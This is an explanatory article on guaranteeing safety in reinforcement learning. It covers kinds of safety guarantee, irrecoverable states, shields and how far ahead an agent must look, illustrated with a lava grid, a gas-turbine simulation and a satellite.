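# Why guaranteeing safe actions in reinforcement learning needs multi-step lookahead, and how hard safe policies are to find

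## What does it mean to guarantee that an agent never acts unsafely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts, it learns to behave in ways that collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain things never happen, or happen only rarely, however much reward they would bring. The strictest requirement is a guarantee that the agent never acts unsafely. What this guarantee means depends on how literally "never" is taken and on what is known about the environment.

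### A small world with lava

Take a grid of three rows and five columns.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| Middle | dry | ice | ice | ice | dry |
| Bottom | start | lava | lava | lava | goal |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Moves from dry cells always work, but each move from an icy cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the agent slide down one cell into the lava instead.

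Each cell is a *state* and each move is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given the current state or the history so far. The states, the actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. An *unsafe state* is one in which the harm has occurred, here a lava cell.

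The agent receives +50 for reaching the goal, −50 for entering the lava and −1 for every move. These values come from the grid-world experiments in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the −50 is for a collision. Reaching the goal or the lava ends the run.

One policy takes the long way round, through the top row, in eight moves and always scores 42. Another crosses the ice in six moves and scores 44 if the agent doesn't slip. The crossing gives the agent three chances to slip, so it ends in lava with probability 1 − 0.999³, about 3 in 1,000. Its average score is still about 43.7, so an agent that maximises average reward will choose the ice.

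A bigger penalty for lava can make the long route the better choice, but no single penalty works for every slip probability, so the designer has to know that probability already. With these numbers, the penalty must exceed roughly 620. If the ice were slippery only one time in a million, it would have to exceed roughly 670,000.

Trained agents show the same gap between score and safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents on a slippery grid beside lava, with a slip probability of 0.1, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The unprotected agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Other agents trained behind a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe before the agent executes them. These shields capped the risk of an action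 at 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded agents earned a high reward early and fell in only a few times, but the shields did not guarantee that they would never fall in.

An agent can also fall into lava for reasons other than ice. In the original lava world of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent trains with the bridge over the lava in one place and then has to cross with the bridge one cell higher or lower. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model in a lava grid that reached the goal in ten steps in one episode, scoring +40, but in another lost track of which column it was in, stepped up into the lava and scored −55.

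### Three promises

Let N be the number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states during a run. A designer can make three kinds of guarantee about N.

An *expected-cost* promise limits the average over all the runs that a policy π can produce:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le \xi.$$

A *risk-threshold* promise limits the probability that anything unsafe happens at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \delta.$$

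An *absolute* promise sets that probability to zero:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) = 0.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven constraint formulations in use and identifies the expected-cost formulation as one of the most popular. It is popular partly because an expected sum of costs has the same mathematical form as an expected sum of rewards, so the same algorithms can handle both.

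In the lava grid, the expected-cost and risk-threshold guarantees are equivalent because lava ends the run, so N can only be 0 or 1. They differ when harm can repeat. Suppose the robot could survive lava and keep walking. One policy spends ten steps in lava in 1% of runs, and another spends a single step there in 10% of runs. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per run, but the second is ten times as likely to touch lava.

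There is a one-way link, since N is at least 1 whenever anything unsafe happens:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

Keeping the average below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 0.01, and Wachi and colleagues describe work that uses the inequality as a cautious substitute for the probability limit. However, the average can exceed 0.01 even when the probability does not. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for robots, a limit on a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but the two limits are not equivalent.

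The phrase "with high probability" can describe the learning process rather than the safety of a single run. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is the probability that learning goes well. If it does, every policy the agent runs meets an *expected-cost* limit, but the cost of a single run can still exceed that limit.

For some systems, neither kind of limit is strict enough. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an expected-cost budget still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs, and requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Mathematically, this is the other two guarantees with ξ or δ set to 0, but it behaves quite differently.

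*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows one difference between promising to limit risk and promising absolute safety. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal odds, and each room has a harmless door and a deadly one. If the promise is a risk of at most 0.5, a policy can take the deadly door in either room but not in both, because then the agent would always die. So whether the agent may take the deadly door in the left room depends on what it would have done in the right room, which it never entered. Under an absolute promise, both deadly doors are ruled out, and each room can be considered separately.

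Heck and colleagues point out that an absolute safety rule blocks every action that could lead to harm later with any probability, however tiny. That may leave the agent very little to do, and in many settings absolute safety is impossible. In the lava grid, the rule forbids stepping onto the ice, which is harmless in itself but *irrecoverable*, meaning that from there no policy can guarantee that the agent stays out of the lava. The agent can still use the top row. If that were icy too, the agent could guarantee safety only by staying on the left-hand side, for example by bumping into the wall forever and losing one point per bump.

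### Why the odds drop out

Absolute safety depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. This simplifies much of the theory.

This is because, under a fixed policy, the probability of a run that ends in lava is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the agent's own choices if it picks at random. That product is positive if every step is possible and zero otherwise. The policy therefore has some chance of reaching lava exactly when a chain of possible steps leads there, whether each step has probability 0.5 or 0.000001. The same holds for an unlimited horizon, because a fall has to happen at some finite step.

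Raskin and Sankur (2014) recall in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* that whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 from a given state depends only on which next states have non-zero probability (the *supports* of the transition probabilities). They also note that safety with probability 1 is equivalent to "sure" safety, where every possible run is safe. We can therefore treat the environment as an opponent who always picks the worst possible next state.

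According to *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022), if an MDP with finitely many states has policies with risk arbitrarily close to zero, it also has a policy with risk of exactly zero. So if no policy has zero risk, every policy's risk is at least some fixed positive amount.

An absolute guarantee depends on what counts as "possible". Calling a cell dry means claiming that the chance of slipping there is exactly zero, and nobody knows that about a real floor. The guarantee is about the model, and it applies to the real world to the extent that the model includes everything that can happen.

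### Who knows what

So who has the model? There are four standard assumptions, and the difficulty of finding safe actions turns on which one applies.

With an *explicit model*, the planner has a table that lists every state and transition. The lava grid needs only fifteen states with up to four actions each, so its table is small. For large problems, the size of the table is the obstacle. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) observe in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that just reading the input can take time proportional to the square of the number of states.

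A *compact model* describes the environment using variables and rules. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, by Kearns and Koller, gives the example of a robot whose next location may depend on its position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying. Rules like that keep the description short, even though the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding thirty on/off switches to the lava grid would give it about 16 billion states, but the rules might still fit on a page.

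A *black-box simulator* takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state and reward, without revealing the rules behind them. Kearns and colleagues rank it between explicit tables, which give more information, and one continuous stream of experience, which gives less. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) distinguishes a global simulator, which accepts any state, from a local one, which accepts only states the learner has already visited.

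Last, the agent may have *nothing but experience*. It acts, sees what happens and continues from the state it reached. At best it can begin a new episode from the start; in the harsher version it can never reset. In a simulator, falling into lava only uses some computing time, but here it is the harm that the guarantee was meant to exclude.

These differences affect which promise a planner can make. Suppose a planner has only a simulator of the lava grid and tries one move on the ice 1,000 times. The probability that it never sees a slip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More samples lower that probability without ever making it zero, so sampling alone can support a risk threshold but not an absolute promise. That requires knowledge from another source. Oh and colleagues, for instance, assume that every training episode starts in a safe region and that a perfect safety filter, one that blocks exactly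 the unsafe actions, already exists.

### Easy and hard problems

Even with a full model, computing an answer can take too long. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes an input of length 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second. One that takes exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ, would need some 40 trillion years.

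The form of the model determines the length of the input. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states is efficient when the model is an explicit table. When the model is the page of rules with thirty switches, the same algorithm has to work through 16 billion states, and each additional switch doubles the work.

For a large class of problems, checking a proposed answer is easy even where finding one seems not to be. The standard example is 3SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables (some of them negated) joined by "or":

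(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄), (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄).

The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Here, setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ and x₄ to false makes them all true, as anyone can check in seconds. Finding such values can be much harder, because n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

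NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, lists whether P equals NP as an open question, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still called it unsolved at the end of November 2026. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ.

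A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one usually gives a *reduction*, such as a polynomial-time translation of any 3SAT formula into an instance of the problem with the same yes-or-no answer. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would yield one for every problem in NP. In proofs about safety, the reduction typically turns a formula into an environment where a safe policy exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

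*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026) translates a question about a team trying to reach a target against an opponent into a logical formula. This places the question in NP, meaning that it is no harder than satisfiability. It does not show that the question is hard, which would require a translation in the opposite direction, from satisfiability to the question about the team.

A slow algorithm doesn't show that a problem is hard either, because NP-hardness is a claim about every possible method. Checking every route through the lava grid one by one is slow because the number of routes grows rapidly with their length, but a better method may exist.

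NP-hardness is also a claim about the worst case over a whole family of problems, so no single formula or grid is NP-hard. Many 3SAT formulas are trivial. For example, if every clause contains a variable without "not", setting every variable to true satisfies the formula. Modern solvers also routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables. If finding safe policies is NP-hard for some class of environments, no algorithm is both fast and correct on all of them unless P = NP. A particular warehouse robot may still be easy to keep safe, perhaps because its environment has structure that the worst cases lack.

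## Why is it not enough to check the next step?

The simplest safety check looks one step ahead. It lists every state that a move could lead to next and blocks the move if any of them is unsafe. In the lava grid, this keeps the agent from walking straight into the lava, but not from walking onto the ice. The move from the dry cell at the left end of the middle row to the icy cell beside it always succeeds, and the check allows it because the icy cell isn't lava. Once the agent is on the ice, every move, including the move back, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in lava. The check now blocks all four moves, but it needed to block the move onto the ice.

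### Fatal and supercritical

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues worked at the engineering company Siemens on controlling industrial plants, where an agent that learns by trial and error can wreck the equipment. Their paper *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) defines harm in terms of reward. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a safety threshold τ, and an action is fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition.

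A state is *supercritical*, or irrecoverable, if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. An action is supercritical if it has any chance of leading to such a state. A state is *critical* if some policy can guarantee safety from it but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but may lead to a critical state. All other states and actions are *safe*.

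In the lava grid, the definitions sort the cells like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | safe | critical | critical | critical | safe |
| Middle | critical | supercritical | supercritical | supercritical | critical |
| Bottom | critical (start) | lava | lava | lava | goal |

A one-step check catches only fatal actions. Stepping onto the ice is supercritical but not fatal, so the check allows it.

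"Safe" is narrower here than in most of the literature, where an action is safe if no possible next state is unsafe or irrecoverable. By that definition, the agent can safely walk along the top row. By the 2008 definition, those moves are critical because one wrong move down would then put the agent on the ice. Hans and colleagues also define a safe policy as one that takes only safe actions in safe states and returns to a safe state from every critical one. Taken literally, this would leave the agent in the top-left corner, bumping into the wall forever, since both ways out lead to critical cells. The extra margin is sensible for a learner that may pick a bad action next, but a planner with the full model doesn't need it.

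### A gas turbine

In the lava grid the one-step check is only one step short. Hans and colleagues built a simulation, BurnSim, in which the gap is wider. An operator wants as much power as possible from a gas turbine, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. The state consists of the fuel level f and the humming h. The agent can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it or increase it by 0.05, within the range from 0 to just under 1. The humming then follows from the new fuel level:

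$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right).$$

Each step multiplies the humming by 2f, so it grows when the fuel is above one half and shrinks when the fuel is below, down to a floor of f/5. The reward is high for fuel and low for humming:

$$r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

A reward below τ = −1 is fatal. There is no randomness.

Suppose the turbine has just arrived at fuel 0.90 and humming 2.0. The paper does not work through this case, but its equations settle what happens. The reward for arriving there is about 3.1, far above the fatal threshold and more than two and a half times the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages. Judged by its reward, the turbine is doing splendidly. The most cautious thing the agent can do now is to cut the fuel at every step:

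| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | 0.90 | 2.00 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8.16 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 11.42 | −3.13 |

The fourth step is fatal. The fuel comes down too slowly, and while it is above one half the humming keeps growing.

No other sequence of actions does better. The fuel cannot fall faster than 0.05 per step, so after four steps the humming is at least 2 × 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4, or 11.42, whatever the agent does. The humming that a fuel level can tolerate without a fatal reward is

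$$\frac{f}{5} + 5\sqrt{1 + 4f^2},$$

which rises with the fuel. At 0.95, the highest level within reach, it comes to about 10.9. So every possible sequence contains a fatal transition by the fourth step at the latest. The turbine was lost when it reached humming 2.0, although the state passes a one-step check, a two-step check and a three-step check. Only a check of four steps or more rejects it.

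Four steps is not a fixed limit either. At fuel 0.90, the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states is at a humming of about 0.73. From a humming of 0.74 at the same fuel level, the agent can cut the fuel seven times without a fatal reward, but the eighth cut brings one, and no other sequence of actions lasts longer. The closer an irrecoverable state is to the boundary, the longer the agent can go without a fatal reward.

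*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models. It argues that many of their guardrails assess risk separately at each token or step, so an unsafe outcome may become apparent only after the model has committed to it. The paper contrasts this with autonomous driving, where engineers work backwards from collisions to the states that can lead to them and restrict the controls accordingly.

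### The worst reward to come

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it, and a sum can hide a fatal step behind enough good ones. Hans and colleagues therefore changed the Bellman equation, the standard formula that defines the value of an action through the values of the actions after it. Their version keeps track of the single worst reward:

$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right].$$

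Here R is the reward for going from state s to state s′ with action a. The inner minimum is the smaller of that reward and the worst later reward if the agent chooses as well as possible from s′ onwards. The outer minimum picks out the least favourable s′ that can occur. If an action's value is at least τ, some policy can follow it without ever making a fatal transition; otherwise, the action is fatal or supercritical.

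For the turbine at fuel 0.90 and humming 2.0, the equation gives these values, again by direct calculation:

| Action | Reward on the next step | Worst reward to come |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 3.09 | −178 |
| Keep | 2.77 | −48.5 |
| Decrease | 2.47 | −14.2 |

The two columns rank the actions in opposite orders. An agent that looks one step ahead and takes the best reward will add fuel, which is the worst of the three actions. All three actions are already supercritical because their values are below −1, but cutting the fuel does the least damage.

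Solving the equation means looking further ahead with each round of calculation. If we start by assuming that nothing bad lies in the future, one round gives the worst reward within one step, two rounds give the worst within two steps, and so on. For the turbine state, the best achievable values after successive rounds are 3.09, 1.84, −0.32 and −3.13, and they settle at −14.2 after eight rounds. The starting point matters because the equation also has useless solutions. For example, it holds if every action has the same value, lower than any possible reward. This is why Hans and colleagues ask for a "non-trivial" solution.

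Once a planner has the right values, checking the next step *is* enough. Suppose it can identify every irrecoverable state and blocks each action that has any chance of reaching one or of causing harm directly. In a recoverable state, some policy guarantees safety, and the first action of that policy is always allowed. Every allowed action leads to another recoverable state, where the same reasoning applies, so the agent never gets stuck and never comes to harm. The rule also doesn't block too much, because no policy with zero risk would take a blocked action. Heck and colleagues state this as a theorem about classical shields, which are both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that they never interfere with a policy that is already safe. They also prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield has both properties.

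So if the safety guarantee is absolute, the planner can do the lookahead in advance by working out which states are irrecoverable. The check during operation can then look just one step ahead.

In their own experiments, Hans and colleagues had the agent estimate these values while exploring. It used the lowest reward it observed after taking an action and then following a backup policy, which returns the turbine to familiar states. The agent started from a safe state and gradually widened the area it explored. In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple rule fixed in advance. In the other, the agent used the altered equation to learn the policy from a teacher's run of 324 transitions.

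Exploration was safe in both experiments and covered large parts of the state space. The learned backup policy was the weaker of the two, so with it the agent gave up on some actions earlier than necessary and explored less. The data from either experiment were still enough for a neural-network method to find a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166. Planning directly on the data gave an average reward of 1.164 for the first experiment and 1.132 for the second.

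This is encouraging, but BurnSim has two state variables and no randomness, and the agent's safety estimates had no error bounds. Hans and colleagues left those bounds, high-dimensional problems and tests on a real plant for later work.

### Certain harm and harm that can't be ruled out

For the turbine, "no policy can guarantee safety" and "harm is certain" mean the same thing. Each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so if no sequence guarantees safety, every sequence ends in harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume deterministic dynamics and define irrecoverable states as those that lead to harm whatever the agent does. An example is a car moving too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop. They note that their definition is similar to the 2008 definitions.

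When transitions are random, a state can be irrecoverable even though harm there is very unlikely. An agent on the ice can't rule out falling into the lava, so the ice is irrecoverable. But the agent can try to step up onto the dry top row, and will succeed 999 times in 1,000.

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state a dead-end if it leads to an undesired final state whatever the agent does. The agent may keep acting for some time after entering a dead-end, much as the turbine keeps running for three more steps with no fatal reward.

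Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea to patients with sepsis in intensive care, and their method gives a number that separates the two cases. They make a copy of the decision problem in which a bad final outcome earns −1 and everything else earns 0, with no discounting of the future. The total reward is then −1 in every run that ends badly, so the best achievable average is minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad end. For each treatment, they break that lowest probability into three parts:

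$$\text{lowest probability of a bad end} = p_{\text{dead-end}} + p_{\text{at once}} + p_{\text{later}}.$$

The first term is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and the second is the probability that it leads immediately to the bad outcome. The third covers cases where the patient later dies through bad luck despite getting the best treatment at every further step.

Let m be the lowest achievable probability of harm from a given state. The state is recoverable if m is 0, a dead-end if m is 1, and irrecoverable but not a dead-end if m is in between. The ice is in this last group, with m = 0.001. For the move onto the ice, the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.001. A check that looked only for dead-ends would let the agent cross, however many steps ahead it looked.

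An absolute guarantee of safety has to exclude every state with m above zero. In intensive care, that would exclude nearly every state, because few patients have a treatment plan with no risk of death. Fatemi and colleagues instead limit how often a policy may choose a treatment. The limit is one minus the lowest probability of a bad outcome that can be achieved after that treatment. If a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death even with perfect care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule reduces risk but doesn't guarantee safety, since it would let the agent in the lava grid step onto the ice up to 99.9% of the time.

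The medical results show that looking past the next outcome can reveal danger early. The method estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. Its estimated values also showed serious deterioration four to eight hours before the clinicians intervened. These figures come from past records, so nobody could test whether other treatments would have saved the patients.

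### One step and "two steps" in orbit

Satellites raise the same problem. In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) trained an agent to run a simulated Earth-observing satellite. The agent chooses between charging the battery, slowing the reaction wheels (which spin to turn the satellite) and two ways of taking images. The satellite is unsafe if its charge drops below 20% or its wheels exceed 80% of their top speed. To build shields, the researchers divided the relevant conditions into 100 states and estimated the transition probabilities by simulating each action 10,000 times from each state.

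They report that shields allowing no risk "never produced a safe action" in their case studies, so they designed three shields that allow a small risk, p = 0.05.

The *one-step* shield allows an action if the probability that the next state is unsafe is less than p. It allows the action even if no action is acceptable in the next state, and Reed and colleagues state that it gives no long-term guarantee. This shield would let the turbine run at humming 2.0.

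The *two-step* shield starts with a list of the unsafe states. It allows an action only if the probability of entering a listed state is less than p. It then adds any state with no allowed action to the list. This may leave other states with no allowed action, so the procedure repeats until the list stops growing.

The procedure looks further ahead than its name suggests. If the turbine went through it, the state at fuel 0.75 and humming 8.16 would join the list in the first round, because every action from there is fatal. The state before it would join in the second round, and the state at fuel 0.90 and humming 2.0 in the fourth. A check of exactly two steps would never reject that last state. Reed and colleagues explain that two steps suffice because transition probabilities in an MDP do not depend on the past, but the recursion is also necessary. It makes "safe after one more step" mean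 "in a state that itself has an acceptable action", and the same condition applies at every later step.

The third shield, called *Q-optimal*, calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state over a chosen horizon, which may be infinite. It allows an action if that probability is below p.

The researchers tested each shield in 1,000 simulated deployments of 90 actions each, with agents that had trained without a shield. Some agents had learned only the imaging task, and others had also learned the safety rules.

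| Shield | Violations, task-only agent | Violations, task-and-safety agent | Task completed, task-only agent | Task completed, task-and-safety agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 11.7% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| One-step | 0.4% | 0.6% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Two-step | 0.6% | 0.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Q-optimal | 0.2% | 0.4% | 79.9% | 85.2% |

The one-step shield did as well as the two-step one, and the shields differed by only a handful of runs in 1,000. Reed and colleagues suspect that their model was too pessimistic. For example, it records how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction, so the shields have to allow for the worst orientation, and all three end up similarly cautious. A vague model can supply a margin of safety that the short lookahead lacks, but other systems won't necessarily have that margin, so this result doesn't show that one-step checks are enough in general.

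The measured violation rates are also far better than anything the one-step and two-step shields promise. A 5% risk at each of 90 steps leaves, in the worst case, a probability of only 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, of getting through safely. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a general version of this bound for shields that look n steps ahead and accept a risk of at most λ per action. Provided that the agent starts in a state with an allowed action and never reaches a harmless state without one, the probability of harm within n′ steps is at most

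$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{n'}.$$

The lookahead n does not appear in the bound, and the worst-case example shows why. An agent has one harmless action and one that causes harm with probability λ. The shield rates the risky action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, so it allows the action. It does the same at the next step. Looking further ahead doesn't help because the shield still accepts a new risk at every step.

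The proviso about running out of allowed actions also matters, because Scarbro and colleagues show that a shield with a fixed horizon can allow an action that leads, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to a "stuck" state where it allows no actions. This is the same failure as in the ice example, except that the shield checks n steps ahead instead of one. In their example, a longer lookahead would have kept the agent out of the stuck state.

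In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), Reed and Lahijanian returned to the satellite with a finer model of 51,450 states and 35 actions. This time "two steps" literally meant the next two one-minute steps, over which the satellite had to remain safe with a risk below 5%. The method could verify this for 59.6% of the states. All 1,000 simulated satellites survived ten orbits of randomly chosen actions with the resulting shield, and all of them failed without it. When the researchers required safety at all times instead, the method found no safe action in any state. They attributed this to uncertainty in the model, which again leaves out details such as the direction of the wheels' spin.

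For some systems, even a perfect model cannot guarantee safety forever. Reed and Lahijanian assume that random disturbances have a maximum size because arbitrarily large ones, however rare, would eventually push the system out of any bounded safe region. The probability of staying inside forever would then be zero.

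## How far ahead does an agent have to look?

No fixed number of lookahead steps is enough for every environment. But in any environment with finitely many states, an agent never needs to look ahead more steps than there are states. Both facts have short proofs.

An action passes a *k-step check* if the agent can take it and then follow some policy so that it avoids unsafe states for k steps, counting that action as the first. The policy has to work for every outcome with non-zero probability, but it can depend on what has happened so far.

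### A corridor one cell too long

An agent starts in a room where it can wait safely forever. A door leads into a corridor of k cells, where k can be any number. Once inside, the agent must move forward one cell at every step, and the corridor ends in a pit.

If the agent goes through the door, it reaches the first cell after one step, the last cell after k steps and the pit after k + 1. A k-step check stops at the last cell, so it allows the move through the door. One step later, the pit is k steps away and the check detects it, but by then the agent can only walk on.

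A check of k + 1 steps would have kept the agent in the room. That check also fails if the corridor is one cell longer, so no k works in every environment. The example needs only k + 2 states and no randomness, and it holds even if the agent has a complete map. With k = 1, it is essentially the ice in the lava grid.

### Why n steps are enough

In an environment with n states, at least one of them unsafe, we can build a list of states in rounds. The list starts with the unsafe states. Each round adds the states in which every available action has some chance of leading to a state already on the list.

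After i rounds, the list contains exactly the states from which no policy can guarantee i safe steps. For i = 0, these are the unsafe states. Suppose the claim holds for i. A state still off the list after round i + 1 has an action whose possible next states were all off the list after round i. From each of those states, some policy guarantees i more safe steps, so the agent can guarantee i + 1 in total. If a state is added in round i + 1, every action there may lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee i more safe steps.

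The process ends when a round adds nothing, because the next round would apply the same test to the same list. The list starts with at least one state and can't hold more than n, so it grows at most n − 1 times. A state that is not on the list after n − 1 rounds will therefore never be added, and it has an action that always leads to another state not on the list. From there, the agent can stay safe forever by choosing such an action at every step. Every state on the list is unsafe or irrecoverable.

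To judge an action, the planner needs one step for the action itself and at most n − 1 more for the states it may lead to, so n steps always suffice. This bound is close to the best possible, since the corridor has k + 2 states and requires checking k + 1 steps ahead.

Most environments need far fewer steps than the bound. The lava grid has 15 states, but the first round adds the ice to the list and later rounds add nothing, so a two-step check is enough. Adding thirty on/off switches that don't affect the lava would raise the bound to 16 billion steps, but two would still be enough. The number of steps needed depends on how long harm can take to arrive once the agent can no longer rule it out, and the number of states only sets an upper limit on that delay.

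### Braking distance

With infinitely many states, there may be no limit to how far ahead an agent has to look. For example, a car might travel v metres per step and be able to slow by one metre per step each time it brakes. Under full braking it moves v − 1 metres, then v − 2, and so on, stopping after v(v − 1)/2 metres. If a wall is half a metre short of that point, the car hits it on step v − 1, and braking less never delays the crash. Starting at 10 metres per step, the car crashes on step 9, and starting at 1,000, it crashes on step 999. If the car has no top speed, then for every k there is a state from which a crash is certain but more than k steps away.

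Thomas and colleagues also motivate their method with a braking car. A planner for a real car never has to look further ahead than the time the car needs to stop. They generalize this by assuming that there is a number H\* such that, from every irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state within H\* steps. For the car with the wall, H\* is its top speed minus one.

The gas turbine also has a braking time. Lowering the fuel from its highest level, 0.95, to 0.50 takes at most nine cuts, and with further cuts the humming shrinks faster than the level the turbine can tolerate. So if nine cuts in a row cause no fatal reward, the agent can safely keep cutting.

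Given H\*, a large enough penalty can replace a separate check before each action. Thomas and colleagues alter the environment so that an unsafe state traps the agent and gives it a penalty of C at every step from then on. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, with γ below 1.

Consider an action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. At best, the agent collects r_max for H\* steps and then pays C forever, which is worth

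$$\frac{r_{\max}\left(1-\gamma^{H^*}\right) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. At worst it collects r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always the better one if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

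With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H\* is 10, 1.7 if it is 100 and 23,000 if it is 1,000. The first threshold is small because the agent incurs C at every step forever, and the last is large because harm 1,000 steps away counts only about 0.00004 times as much as harm now.

In the lava grid, no single penalty was right for every slip probability. One penalty is enough here because transitions are deterministic, so an action either makes harm certain or leaves a way to avoid it. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random transitions. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of harm after it is at least p whatever the agent does next, and they assume that harm then follows within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they note that q can't exceed p, so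 this condition never holds.

The derivation also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world. For an agent that must learn this, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. Suppose the learned model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If any action is then worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), the highest-valued action is safe. In states unlike any the agent has experienced, the sets are likely to be so wide that no action reaches this threshold.

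In tests, a practical version of the method controlled four simulated robots: Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The robots had to move forward without falling over or, in Cheetah's case, without touching the ground with its head. The agent learned several models of the robot and practised on imagined runs of ten steps, which worked slightly better than runs of five. Much longer runs would have been less accurate, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and the errors build up. Averaged over five training runs per robot, the method earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods that don't use a model, with a fraction of their safety violations.

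It didn't eliminate violations. The agent started with random actions and an untrained model, and nobody knew the true H\* for these robots. The researchers also averaged over the learned models, because taking the worst case had seemed too cautious and had hindered exploration. Averaging helped the agent learn but dropped the condition the proof relies on.

### Horizons from 6 to 200 steps

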